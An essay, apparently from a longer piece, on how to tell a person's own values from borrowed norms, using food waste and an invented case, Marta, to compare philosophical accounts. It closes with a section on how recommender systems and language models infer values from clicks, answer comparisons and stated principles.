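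This would reliably expose the brother, who looks for lit rooms only when his sister visits and would be delighted to have a motion sensor. But the sister would be delighted too, because she wants to waste less electricity and a sensor would do that better than she can. Her considered belief therefore looks instrumental by Edelman's criteria. He also explicitly excludes visions of how everybody ought to behave, such as "people shouldn't waste energy". His interview is better suited to finding people like the cook, if she regards using things up as part of cooking well.

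There is also little evidence yet that the method works. Edelman has found that the signs of a constitutive policy almost always coincide, but his 2021 draft gives no data, and its appendix for a sample interview is marked "to be done". He acknowledges that the method requires more introspection and eloquence than observing choices does, and that its results are much harder to verify. An articulate person who has borrowed a norm might well do better in such an interview than an inarticulate person who has thought about the norm for years.

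### Judging other people's true selves

All six tests leave room for interpretation. A researcher has to decide whether a 20-point difference reflects conformity or learning, and whether someone's guilt comes from what a parent taught them or from a principle they hold themselves. Research on what people call the "true self" suggests that such decisions depend partly on what the person making them approves of.

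*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated a 2014 experiment with 803 Americans. Participants read about people whose behaviour had become morally better or worse, such as a neglectful parent who changes. They said whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, which the researchers described as the deepest and most essential part of someone's being, or from a "surface self", described as things learned from society or others. Participants were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the true self. Whether the change was good or bad accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation in the answers, compared with 39% in the much smaller original experiment.

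The two options in this experiment don't allow for a value that is both socialised and considered. Someone who becomes a caring parent may have learned how from their own mother, but participants could only choose what was essential to the person, what came from others, or neither. Their answers suggest that people tend to overlook the social origins of behaviour they admire.

In a second experiment, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to see the true self in changes towards their own political values. This effect was much larger in the replication than in the original. Lee and Feldman also found that people were somewhat more likely to attribute a change to the true self when they thought society approved of it, although the correlations were mostly between 0.07 and 0.30.

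Inner conflicts raise the same problem, because an observer has to decide which side is the real person. *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports a study in which nearly 1,200 people considered cases where someone's gut feeling favoured an act and careful thought opposed it, or the other way round. Some acts were harmless, such as buying a sandwich, and others were bad, such as stealing one. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no true preference, participants rated whether the person truly preferred to do it. Some imagined another person in this position, and others imagined themselves.

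| Person with the conflict | Harmless act | Bad act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else | 3.94 | 2.95 | 0.99 |
| Oneself | 4.03 | 2.31 | 1.72 |

People were less willing to say that somebody truly preferred an act when the act was bad, and the difference was larger when they imagined themselves as that person. Whether gut feeling or reasoning favoured the act mattered much less (3.44 compared with 3.18).

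This needn't be a bias, because most people really don't want to steal sandwiches, and participants may know this especially well about themselves. But the researchers also gave 409 adults stories about political conflicts, in which liberals and conservatives disagree about which side is good. In one, Sarah's gut feeling is not to believe in global warming, but after thinking for a long time she feels it is a serious problem. Participants said how each character should find out what they truly preferred.

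| Gut feeling favours | Liberals: trust the gut | Liberals: think for a long time | Conservatives: trust the gut | Conservatives: think for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liberal option | 56% | 35% | 32% | 59% |
| The conservative option | 35% | 56% | 62% | 31% |

Both groups recommended whichever method led to the option they were likely to favour themselves. Fewer than 6% of their answers recommended following what other people would choose or advise, so they seem to have sincerely believed that they were comparing gut feelings with deliberation. In another of the studies, participants predicted whether an undecided man or woman would get a vaccine and explained their predictions. Of these explanations, 55% also appealed to gut feelings or deliberation and only 12% to norms. Yet participants who were vaccinated or planning to be were considerably more likely to predict that the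 person would get the vaccine.

Another possible explanation is that people assume others are like them. To test the role of approval, the researchers described somebody with mixed feelings about abortion as either fundamentally good or fundamentally bad. Participants' own views differed from the view they attributed to the person by an average of 2.13 points out of 6 when the person was described as good and 2.75 when described as bad. People may expect good people to agree with them, but then approval still affects their judgement. The effect is sometimes small. In a further study, Democrats' and Republicans' average judgements of other people's true preferences on political issues differed by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

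People don't judge someone's true self by approval alone. *Kyungmin Nam on agency, morality, and authenticity* describes a study about Daniel, a student who either becomes a musician against his parents' wishes or gives in to them and becomes a doctor. He then becomes either calmer and more patient or colder and more impatient. Participants saw more of his true self in good changes than in bad ones, but they saw more of it in a bad change after a free choice than in a good change after parental pressure. Pressure seems to have mattered to them, as it does in our definition of a considered belief, although some may just have thought that musicians are more authentic than doctors. *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four studies in which people didn't always link authenticity with being as moral as possible, and thought that aesthetic pursuits offered a special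 freedom from convention.

Still, a researcher's own approval can easily influence how they sort values about waste. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, note that moral judgements affect what people think somebody values and whether they think that person has shown weakness of will. Suppose a family condemns waste but fills its bin every week. An observer who admires thrift may say that the family really does value thrift and fills the bin out of weakness. Another, who thinks people worry too much about leftovers, may say that the family borrowed its disapproval from a grandmother and that the bin shows what it really wants. Each observer can find a test that seems to support their view.

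Asking people which desires they want to have doesn't avoid the problem. The philosopher Joshua Knobe discusses an example in which Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving isn't part of her true self, which might be because they respect her wish or because they think heroin is bad for her. To find out which, we could ask about someone with a good desire and a bad wish, such as a woman who feels an urge to share her food but wishes she were more selfish. Knobe states his own view of such wishes in the title of his post, *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024).

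Deferring to the majority is no safer. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* discusses Nyholm and O'Neill's suggestion that, when it is unclear which of a patient's states of mind expresses the true self, we favour the one whose values fall within a widely endorsed range. The paper objects that authenticity is supposed to concern what is meaningful to the individual, so it is odd to judge it by other people's values. Doctors who did so might override a patient for the patient's own good while claiming to respect the patient's autonomy. In a survey about waste, the same rule would count nearly every condemnation of waste as authentic, including borrowed ones, because nearly everybody condemns it.

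*The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* argues that nobody can develop a method for reliably recognising authentic desires in other people. It deals with medical consent, where a doctor who misjudged a patient might interfere with the patient's life without justification. A researcher who only wants to know how many people would stop condemning waste in private doesn't need to judge each person and can get a reasonable estimate from random groups.

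Researchers can also limit the influence of their own opinions by deciding in advance what would count as a borrowed norm, and by hiding what each rule is about before anyone classifies the records. A colleague would then read that a person stopped following a rule in private but still held it after learning new facts, without knowing whether the rule was to save food or to throw it away.

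## Which should count as what a person values?

A colleague who doesn't know what a rule is about can classify people without favouring the values she likes. But she still needs to know which facts about a person determine what that person values, and philosophers disagree about this even when they agree on the facts.

Take an invented case in which we know everything relevant. Marta's parents taught her never to leave food on her plate. At 45 she still finishes every meal, often well after she is full. She sincerely says that leaving food is wrong. On some evenings, when her stomach hurts, she wishes she didn't care. Does she value clearing her plate?

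She values it if we go by her choices or her sincere statements. The answer is less clear if we go by the desires she wants to act on. If we go by what she would want with better information and a clear head, we would first have to work out what that is.

### Her choices

On the first view, Marta values a clean plate more than a comfortable stomach, because that is what she chooses. This view is attractive because nobody else gets to tell her she is wrong about her own life. Edelman rejects it but understands the worry that if we stop treating choices as decisive, somebody may start imposing "better values" from above. Choices also reflect whatever mattered to the person at the time, from morality to whim.

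Samuelson, who founded the revealed preference approach, didn't intend it to settle what a person values. Edelman quotes his 1938 warning that nothing in his theory touched on the problem of welfare economics.

Some economists reply that people always maximise their own utility as they see it, however selfish or altruistic they are. Johansson-Stenman (2002), in *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed*, answers that this is true but uninformative if "utility" just means whatever a person's choices maximise. In the same sense, footballers minimise whatever quantity their movements on the pitch happen to minimise, which shows only that they don't run about at random. If "utility" means well-being instead, the claim is informative but may be false, and Marta's stomach ache suggests that it sometimes is.

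Marta's choices may also conflict with each other. Suppose she orders a starter instead of a main course whenever she can, so that there is less to finish. Johansson-Stenman asks why people would ever want fewer options unless they cared about something other than getting what they choose. If Marta orders the starter to keep herself from finishing a larger meal, it is odd to treat her finishing meals as the best guide to what she values.

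Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, explains how people can do things they don't value. "What I want most" can mean what I desire most strongly or what I value most, and these may differ. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no good in the injury, not even a small one that his other values outweigh.

Watson adds that we can't tell whether a person values something or merely desires it from what they want alone. People may want to eat because they are hungry, because food is nourishing or because eating is pleasant. Marta is no longer hungry when she takes the last few mouthfuls. She may take them because she judges it right or because an unfinished plate makes her anxious. Watson would say that she values what she is doing only in the first case.

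### Her sincere statements

Watson, following Plato, holds that valuing something means judging it good, and that anyone who judges something good also wants it to some degree. On this view, if Marta really judges that leaving food is wrong, she values clearing her plate even on a night when nausea makes her stop eating. Her sincere statements are then better evidence of her values than what she leaves on her plate.

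Two of Watson's examples suggest also asking Marta whether she sees any good in stopping when she is full. In one, a celibate man thinks there is something to be said for sex but more to be said for abstinence, so he regards celibacy as a worthwhile sacrifice. In the other, a man thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he loses anything by resisting them. Similarly, Marta might think that stopping would be pleasant and healthy but that thrift matters more. Or she might regard her wish to stop as mere greed or fussiness, which gives her no reason to stop. In either case she would tell an interviewer that leaving food is wrong, but only in the first would she have weighed thrift against something else she values.

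The second man's case also shows a weakness in relying on people's judgements. If a preacher frightened him into his opinion of his desires, we should examine that opinion at least as much as the desires. We can use Watson's distinction to identify what he values, but not to determine whether he has good grounds for valuing it.

People can also be sincerely wrong about what they prefer. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have a preference because they think it sophisticated. They may eventually convince themselves and no longer know what they really prefer. Harsanyi calls such preferences spurious and thinks we should ignore them. But they are hard to identify, because someone who has deceived herself will pass any test of sincerity.

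### The desires she wants to act on

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as finish a meal. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, possibly without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for drugs, so that she can understand her patients, but doesn't want to take any. Frankfurt uses the term second-order volition for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will, unlike a contented addict.

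Marta might wish that the guilt would go away, as she might wish a headache away, without wanting to start leaving food. Or she might want her desire to stop eating to determine what she does. Only the second wish is a second-order volition and would put her in the position of the unwilling addict.

Marta also wishes the rule away only some of the time. If she sides with it while she is cooking and against it while she lies awake with indigestion, then on Frankfurt's account the value is hers at the first time and not at the second. It would be strange to settle this by counting evenings, so that the value stopped being hers once she had wished it away on just over half of them.

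It is also unclear why the higher desire should take priority. A desire about another desire is still a desire, and its source may be just as dubious. Marta may wish she didn't care about leftovers because magazines have been telling her to be thin since she was 15. Then both desires were learned from other people, and the wish isn't more her own just because it is about the other desire. Having no such wish wouldn't prove much either, because people sometimes accept a desire only after failing to get rid of it. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt tried in many articles to find the sense in which a desire really belongs to a person, and that it has proved elusive.

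### What she would want with better information

In an essay reprinted in 1982, Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

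Harsanyi wanted to be able to say that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, without relying on anyone else's idea of what is good. He therefore made a person's own wants the final test of what is good for that person, a principle he called "preference autonomy". On this view, calling a choice bad for someone means that it conflicts with something that person wants more deeply.

In Harsanyi's simplest case, a man with pneumonia asks for a useless medicine because he thinks it is the best one. His informed preference is for the medicine that works. Marta's case is partly similar, since she may believe that finishing her plate saves the food from going to waste. But food she doesn't need does her no good, and only cooking or ordering less would save any. Once she sees this, she may drop her rule about finishing her plate and still dislike waste.

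She may also think that leaving food is disrespectful to the cook, and no fact about nutrition would change that. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his very painful final illness because he preferred to think clearly. Most patients would choose differently, and a doctor who knew every medical fact about Freud couldn't have deduced his preference from them.

Harsanyi accepts whatever a drug addict decides after careful thought, whether to quit or to continue. If an addict seriously wants to quit, as he might show by seeking medical help, quitting is his informed preference even if he keeps taking the drug. By this standard, Marta's occasional wish wouldn't count for much, but a visit to a doctor about her eating would.

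Other philosophers have described the ideal conditions differently. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. These questions can have different answers. If Marta confronted the facts often enough, she might become able to leave food without guilt. But a fully informed adviser, knowing that Marta as she is now would lie awake feeling guilty if she left food, might want her to order half portions and keep clearing her plate.

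Information doesn't always produce informed preferences, though. Johansson-Stenman imagines people who have spent decades drinking water that contains radon, a radioactive gas, and then learn that it can cause lung cancer. Because they can't undo their exposure, they are tempted to conclude that the risk is small. They may then be willing to pay little to have the water treated. Marta has a similar reason to resist the news that her 40 years of discomfort helped nobody.

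Harsanyi also didn't think that every true preference deserves support. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of what is good for society, however carefully people had thought about them. If Marta, after full reflection, would still clear her plate mainly to shame her sister-in-law, Harsanyi would call that a true preference but deny that anyone else had a duty to help her satisfy it.

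### Which ideal self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the claim that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He long regarded a view of this kind as his best guess, but has come to doubt that it can do what its defenders want. The view works well enough for mistakes about means, such as asking for the wrong medicine, but it is much less clear how it could settle which of a person's conflicting values should prevail.

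One difficulty is choosing the ideal conditions. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. We would have to decide whether the ideal version of an altruist has read it. Beforehand she would call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had helped her see more clearly. We can't settle the matter by asking which opinion fits her real values, because the idealising procedure is meant to determine what those are.

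We could let her present attitudes decide whether she reads the novel. But she may be torn about that too, and nothing would then correct any mistakes in those attitudes. Letting her idealised attitudes decide is circular, because we would first need to know how to idealise them. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is whichever one the best voting procedure would select. A skilled brainwasher could also produce a self who approves of the process that produced her, so the ideal self's approval isn't enough.

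Even if everyone agreed on a procedure, it might not give a single result. Marta might reach different convictions depending on whether she read about famine or eating disorders first. It is also hard to say when she would have thought for long enough. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, then asks why it should be ten copies rather than a hundred.

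Knowing more could also give the adviser values that the person finds alien. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. Carlsmith himself would rather have a field of happy puppies. He doesn't know whether this being has understood something he can't or has stopped caring about what he cares about.

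His third objection is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose Marta has all the facts, is thinking clearly and asks what she should do about the potatoes. On this view, she should do whatever she would do if she had all the facts and were thinking clearly. That doesn't help, because she is already in that position and still has to decide. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such decisions, rather than discovering existing ones. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, though he is moderately optimistic that it does.

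Much of the view survives these objections. People can still be wrong about how to get what they want, and their possible ideal selves may agree about a lot. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any of his would devote themselves to eating bricks. Similarly, almost every well-informed version of Marta would see that overeating feeds nobody else, though some might still think that leftovers insult the cook. Marta can treat these possible selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each of them. Their advice would help her most where she is undecided. If she is already sure, deferring to a process she barely understands could lead her to give up something she cares about.

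The question of what a person would want if they were informed may therefore not have a single answer. An experiment that gives people facts and a week to think tests only one way of becoming informed, and another way might have led them to a different view.

### Citizens and shoppers

On all these accounts, each person has one set of values. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that most of us have at least two, because we pursue what we want for ourselves as consumers and what we think is right for the community as citizens.

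Sagoff's main evidence is his own behaviour. He got out of a couple of traffic fines and saved $50, but then helped to vote the corrupt judge out of office. He buys drinks in disposable bottles but urges his state senator to ban them. His car has an "Ecology Now" sticker but leaks oil. He also supports a law that protects the Colorado squawfish, a fish he has no use for.

If Sagoff is right, a person's survey answers and purchases can differ without either being wrong, because she is answering a different question in each. She may even have selfish reasons for both. Suppose that disposable bottles save each of 1,000 residents €1 worth of trouble a week, and that each resident's bottles do €2 of damage, spread evenly over everybody. A resident who switched to returnable bottles on her own would lose €1 and spare herself a fifth of a cent of damage. Under a ban she would still lose €1, but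 she would avoid €2 of damage because everyone else would switch too. She can therefore sensibly buy disposable bottles and vote to ban them.

Sagoff means something stronger than this, since saving the squawfish brings him no benefit. He argues that a citizen who calls something wrong is making a claim that reasons can support or refute, as in arithmetic, so people's willingness to pay is irrelevant. He notes that economists who want policy to be efficient give one another arguments rather than asking how much each would pay for it, and he thinks other people's convictions deserve the same treatment. Sagoff would want to know why Marta thinks leaving food is wrong, not what it is worth to her.

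The two roles don't correspond neatly to surveys and shops, however. People boycott products on principle and vote for lower taxes because they want the money. Changing how a survey addresses people may not change their role either. Johansson-Stenman describes a study by Russell and colleagues that valued a recreation area and worded the questions to bring out private, social or ecological preferences. With each wording, more than 80% of respondents said they had given much weight to the forest's plants and animals. Respondents may have flattered themselves, but the private wording doesn't seem to have turned them into pure consumers.

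Sagoff's distinction also excuses some inconsistencies better than others. A ban on disposable bottles changes what everybody does, so somebody can support it while still buying them. But "leaving food is wrong" applies to the speaker's own dinner, whatever her neighbours do. A household that says this as citizens but throws food away as consumers still needs to explain the inconsistency.

### Does it matter where a value came from?

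Marta didn't choose the rule about plates. The classic argument for being suspicious of values people didn't choose concerns people who had few options. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. He may then seem to lose nothing by going without them, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster calls wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences, and asks why a society should aim to satisfy wants that its own arrangements have shaped.

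Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from preferences changed by learning or deliberate self-training. A farm worker who moves to a city and comes to like it may have learned what cities are like, in which case going back to the farm won't by itself undo the change. If he has merely resigned himself to the city, his old tastes may return if he goes back. A Stoic trains himself to want less deliberately, whereas adaptive preferences form without the person's awareness. Elster also doubts that rulers can simply implant contentment in their subjects. That contentment may suit the rulers, but he thinks people lower their hopes mainly because constant frustration is unbearable.

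Elster tentatively proposes a test for whether preferences are autonomous. Let *x* P₁ *y* mean that someone strictly prefers *x* to *y* when one set of options is open to her, and *x* P₂ *y* that she does so when another set is. For autonomous preferences, there should be no *x* and *y* such that

*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

Elster's test rules out a preference if a change in the available options has reversed the person's ranking. A fox who can't reach the grapes may lose interest in them, but he has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and would rather be free than either. Once inside, he might come to prefer being a guard even to being free. The test seems too strict, though, because learning can also reverse a ranking. Someone who moves to a town with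 good bakers may come to prefer rye bread to white because she has now tasted decent rye.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a similar worry about women with few opportunities. She describes malnourished women in India who did not think of themselves as malnourished, or protest, until a government programme raised the subject, so their earlier silence was poor evidence that they had enough to eat.

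Suppose Marta grew up with too little food. A child who never has food to spare may well decide that she wouldn't want to leave any. But Marta now has plenty, and Elster thinks necessity can't be what shapes people's desire to do something if they know they are free to do it or not. He adds that the desire could still have another disreputable cause. If Marta's parents shouted at her whenever she left food, for example, her desire to finish could come from fear, and Elster's test wouldn't detect it.

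Losing an adaptive preference doesn't necessarily make people happier. Elster asks us to suppose that industrialisation made people's wants grow faster than their incomes. They could then be worse off, by their own reckoning, than their contented grandparents. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to conclude that they should have stayed as they were. Elster disagrees, because he thinks having wants of one's own is sometimes worth a loss of satisfaction.

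None of this shows that a value's social origin is enough to discredit it. Every value has causes, including Marta's wish that she didn't care and the belief that people should think for themselves.

People also pass on rules because the rules work. Harsanyi thinks we mostly benefit from our inclination to follow other people's example and advice, although it sometimes misleads us. He also describes how people misapply what they have learned by carrying a response over to situations that merely resemble the original one, as when somebody distrusts a stranger who has the same accent as a bad teacher. Marta may be doing this with her rule. It made sense for small helpings in a house where food was short, but she now applies it to restaurant portions twice the size.

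The origin of a value matters more when people would have passed it on whether or not it was sound. Suppose Marta starts out thinking that the rule is as likely to be sound as not. If parents like hers teach a rule 90% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it isn't, the fact that they taught it to her should raise her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If her parents would have taught the rule 90% of the time whether it was right or wrong, her estimate should stay at 0.5. So learning that they never thought about the rule doesn't show that it's wrong. It only removes one reason to believe it, and she may have others.

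People can keep some values even after this kind of discovery. Carlsmith notes that people become attached to the town they grew up in, and would have become attached to another if they had grown up there. Hardly anybody thinks this makes the attachment a mistake. It would be different if they thought their town was objectively the best in the world. Similarly, Marta might keep her rule to remember her parents, without believing everyone else should follow it.

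Marta's own reaction to the origin of the rule also matters. Carlsmith describes a woman who is passionate about a cause but would reject her feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress a friend. If Marta learned that her parents had picked up their rule from a wartime poster, she might feel foolish, or she might feel rather proud. Her reaction must depend on what else she cares about, since the poster is the same either way.

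### When other people act on the answer

If the canteen at Marta's workplace wants to serve its customers according to their values, what it should do depends on which account of values it adopts.

| What counts | What the canteen might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Keep serving large plates, since she finishes them | The canteen chose the portion, and she may only be responding to it |
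| Sincere statements | Put up posters against leaving food | She may eat even more when she is full |
| Desires she wants to act on | Offer to serve her less if she asks | She may ask on Monday and regret it on Tuesday |
| Informed preferences | Explain that overeating saves nothing, and serve everyone less | The manager may mistake his own preferences for hers |

The last serious danger is that experts can use the idea of informed preferences to dismiss what people say they want. Sagoff attended a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where residents were frightened by radioactive waste buried nearby. One speaker suggested that, if the residents knew the scientific facts and could decide in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. He later told Sagoff that they were "neurotic" for not recognising their own interests. His argument was much like Harsanyi's, but Harsanyi wanted informed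 preferences to protect people from other people's ideas of their good.

Following uninformed preferences can be just as bad. People who haven't heard of radon will pay nothing to remove it from their water, but Johansson-Stenman thinks the authorities should remove it anyway if the health benefit justifies the cost. The case for overruling choices is strong here because almost everyone wants to avoid lung cancer and the mistake is purely factual. In Marta's case, much of the disagreement isn't about facts.

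Even factual mistakes can be hard to correct for. Suppose a family thinks its leftovers carry a food poisoning risk of 30 in 10,000, when the true figure is 20. A new container cuts the true risk to 10, but the family believes it cuts the risk only to 25. Although the family overestimates the danger, it would pay too little for the container, because the reduction it perceives is half the real one. An official who knew only that people exaggerate the risk might wrongly conclude that they would pay too much. Johansson-Stenman adds that experts have biases too. They may play down unlikely catastrophes that their models can't handle, because they would rather believe that they understand the part that matters.

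Governments that rely on market choices alone aren't neutral either. Sagoff quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who pointed out that such reasoning could justify an authoritarian government that ignored how people voted and went by what they bought. In 1981 the American textile industry argued that a limit on cotton dust in factories was unlawful unless its benefits matched its costs. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three, because Congress had already decided to put workers' health first, as far as that was feasible. Sagoff thinks a country should settle such questions through debate and a vote, because these let people give reasons that a calculation based on their purchases would leave out.

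However, a vote can impose one group's idea of a good life on everybody else, and most people in Marta's canteen would probably vote against waste. Their vote might justify a rule about how much the kitchen cooks, since everyone pays for what it throws away, but it is a much weaker reason for a rule that makes Marta finish her potatoes.

The canteen could instead serve smaller portions and offer free seconds. Marta could then clear her plate without feeling ill, and the manager wouldn't need to know whether she follows the rule from conviction or from fear. If he misjudged how much she wants to eat, she would only have to walk back to the counter, whereas if he fined people for leaving food, she would have to pay the fine or risk another stomach ache.

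## How do recommender systems and AI models learn values when words and choices conflict?

Recommender systems, the programs that pick videos, posts and products for each user, guess what people want from what they have done before, because nobody has interviewed their millions of users. A canteen can serve small portions and let people come back for more, but a video app has to choose what to show next. Chatbot developers face a similar problem but rely more on what people say.

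### Clicks, comparisons and principles

Recommender systems learn largely from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that much research on these systems assumes that the items people are most likely to engage with are the ones they find most rewarding. This is a revealed-preference approach, although users can choose only from what the system shows them.

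The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict text. Developers then often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to revealed preference theory, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count direct comparisons as stated preferences. The second description seems more accurate, because raters don't have to act on their choices. They can prefer an answer that recommends eating leftover soup without eating any themselves.

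Other developers write down principles, such as "be honest", and have a language model compare answers according to them.

| What the system learns from | Choice or statement? | Where social norms enter |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | Choice among options the system picked | People see what their friends liked, and friends may see what they like |
| Comparisons between answers | Mostly statement | Raters follow the developer's instructions and their own idea of a respectable answer |
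| Written principles | Statement | The principles are themselves norms that somebody was willing to state |

Many systems infer people's values from their choices by assuming that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common version, the probability of choosing *c* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the expected value of *c* to the person and β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose a meal app offers a woman leftover soup or a takeaway, and β is 1. If she picks the takeaway 73 times in 100, the app infers that the takeaway is worth one unit more to her than the soup, because *e*/(1 + *e*) is about 0.73.

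The formula allows only for random mistakes. If she always thinks the soup takes an hour when it takes ten minutes, and so orders a takeaway, the app will wrongly infer that she prefers takeaways.

### Eight posts and ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young American adults engage with on social media with what they say they want there. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Four posts were high quality, such as a fact-check, and four were low quality, such as a conspiracy theory. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

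The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24, half of them women. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts but showed no such preference when they scrolled.

The researchers wanted to interview people who had a gap between the two measures, so they excluded those without one. Only four of the 38 candidates had no gap, but a gap was easy to show. A person only had to engage with a low-quality post and then give posts of that type one coin or none. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so someone who clicked on a partisan post and then gave that type one coin was asking for nearly an average share of such posts, which hardly contradicts the click.

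In the interviews, participants built a news feed for a fictional user, such as a young activist, from 15 posts. Most talked about balance and accuracy. On average, their feeds resembled a popularity ranking less than random feeds did. Social norms also had some influence, since participants tended to favour posts the user's friends had liked. Four participants built feeds closer to the popularity ranking. Two of them were deliberately thinking like a social media company, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

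The researchers used fictional users to reduce social desirability bias. However, people choosing posts for somebody else may pick what they think others ought to read, which is closer to voting on a policy than to choosing their own reading.

Participants mostly blamed the platforms for the gap. They said controversy attracts reactions, reactions earn money, and the most opinionated users react most, so they have the most influence on what everyone sees. One complained that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many more in their feed. These explanations may be right about real feeds, but they can't directly explain the gap in the survey, because the researchers chose the eight posts. A simpler explanation is that people react to whatever catches their eye when they have one minute, and think more carefully when they hand out coins.

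### Is scrolling a waste of time?

The study was about the quality of posts, but people can also regard the scrolling itself as a waste. A man might scroll for two hours most evenings and call it a waste of time. His behaviour shows that, at each moment, he would rather see another post than put down his phone, but not that he would choose two hours if he had to decide in advance. He never has to make that decision, because the next post appears by default and stopping takes effort.

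His complaint isn't decisive either. He may have learned from his colleagues that evenings should be productive, and might stop complaining if they admitted to scrolling too. If he wants to rest, two hours of silly videos may serve him well.

Offering him a setting that stops the feed after half an hour would be more informative. If he turns it on without telling anyone and keeps it on for months, he probably doesn't value the other hour and a half. If he turns it off on the second night, he may have given in to temptation or found that he missed the videos. His viewing time would be the same in either case, so an app that learns only from viewing time will count the two hours as a success.

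### Goals and errors

Even a more advanced app couldn't work out from his behaviour alone which of his choices were mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person with two components. The reward function *R* says how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner *p* turns these goals into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

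*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer who knows a person's behaviour, π, and wants to find their goal, *R*, cannot rule out any *R*. For any goal, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, even if only one that ignores the goal.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the goal and the planner. The table applies their argument to a family that buys salad every week and throws half away.

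| Explanation | What the family wants | How it acts on this |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To eat salad and waste little | It overestimates how much it will eat |
| Empty | Nothing | It buys and bins salad regardless |
| Flattering | To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |
| Opposite | To waste food and avoid eating salad | It pursues the reverse of its goals, with the same misjudgement |

The empty and flattering explanations are about as simple as possible because they add almost nothing to a description of what the family does. The opposite explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. If −*p* is a planner that treats every goal as its reverse, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). So we can't even tell whether the family likes or dislikes waste by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations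 are more complex than empty ones because they have to specify how strong each bias is.

More observation wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that we know what the family would do and say in every situation. Saying "We hate waste" is one more piece of behaviour, and it would also fit a family that always says the opposite of what it wants.

People still understand each other fairly well, so they must be assuming something more. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra beliefs normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. For example, to infer how much a cook minds leftovers, we would have to assume that she cooks the best amount given what she expects her guests to eat.

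Several assumptions can narrow down the possible goals. We might assume that people make only random slips, but this fails when their errors are systematic. We might specify known biases, such as present bias, but miss others. Or we might assume that people are nearly rational, then infer their particular biases from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attempt to learn biases and goals in separate steps that ran into significant practical difficulties. We could also assume that people are usually right about what they regret, although Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

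Examining how a person reaches a decision might also help reveal what they value. In one example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but through different steps of reasoning. To use that difference as evidence, we would need to know what each step in her brain represents.

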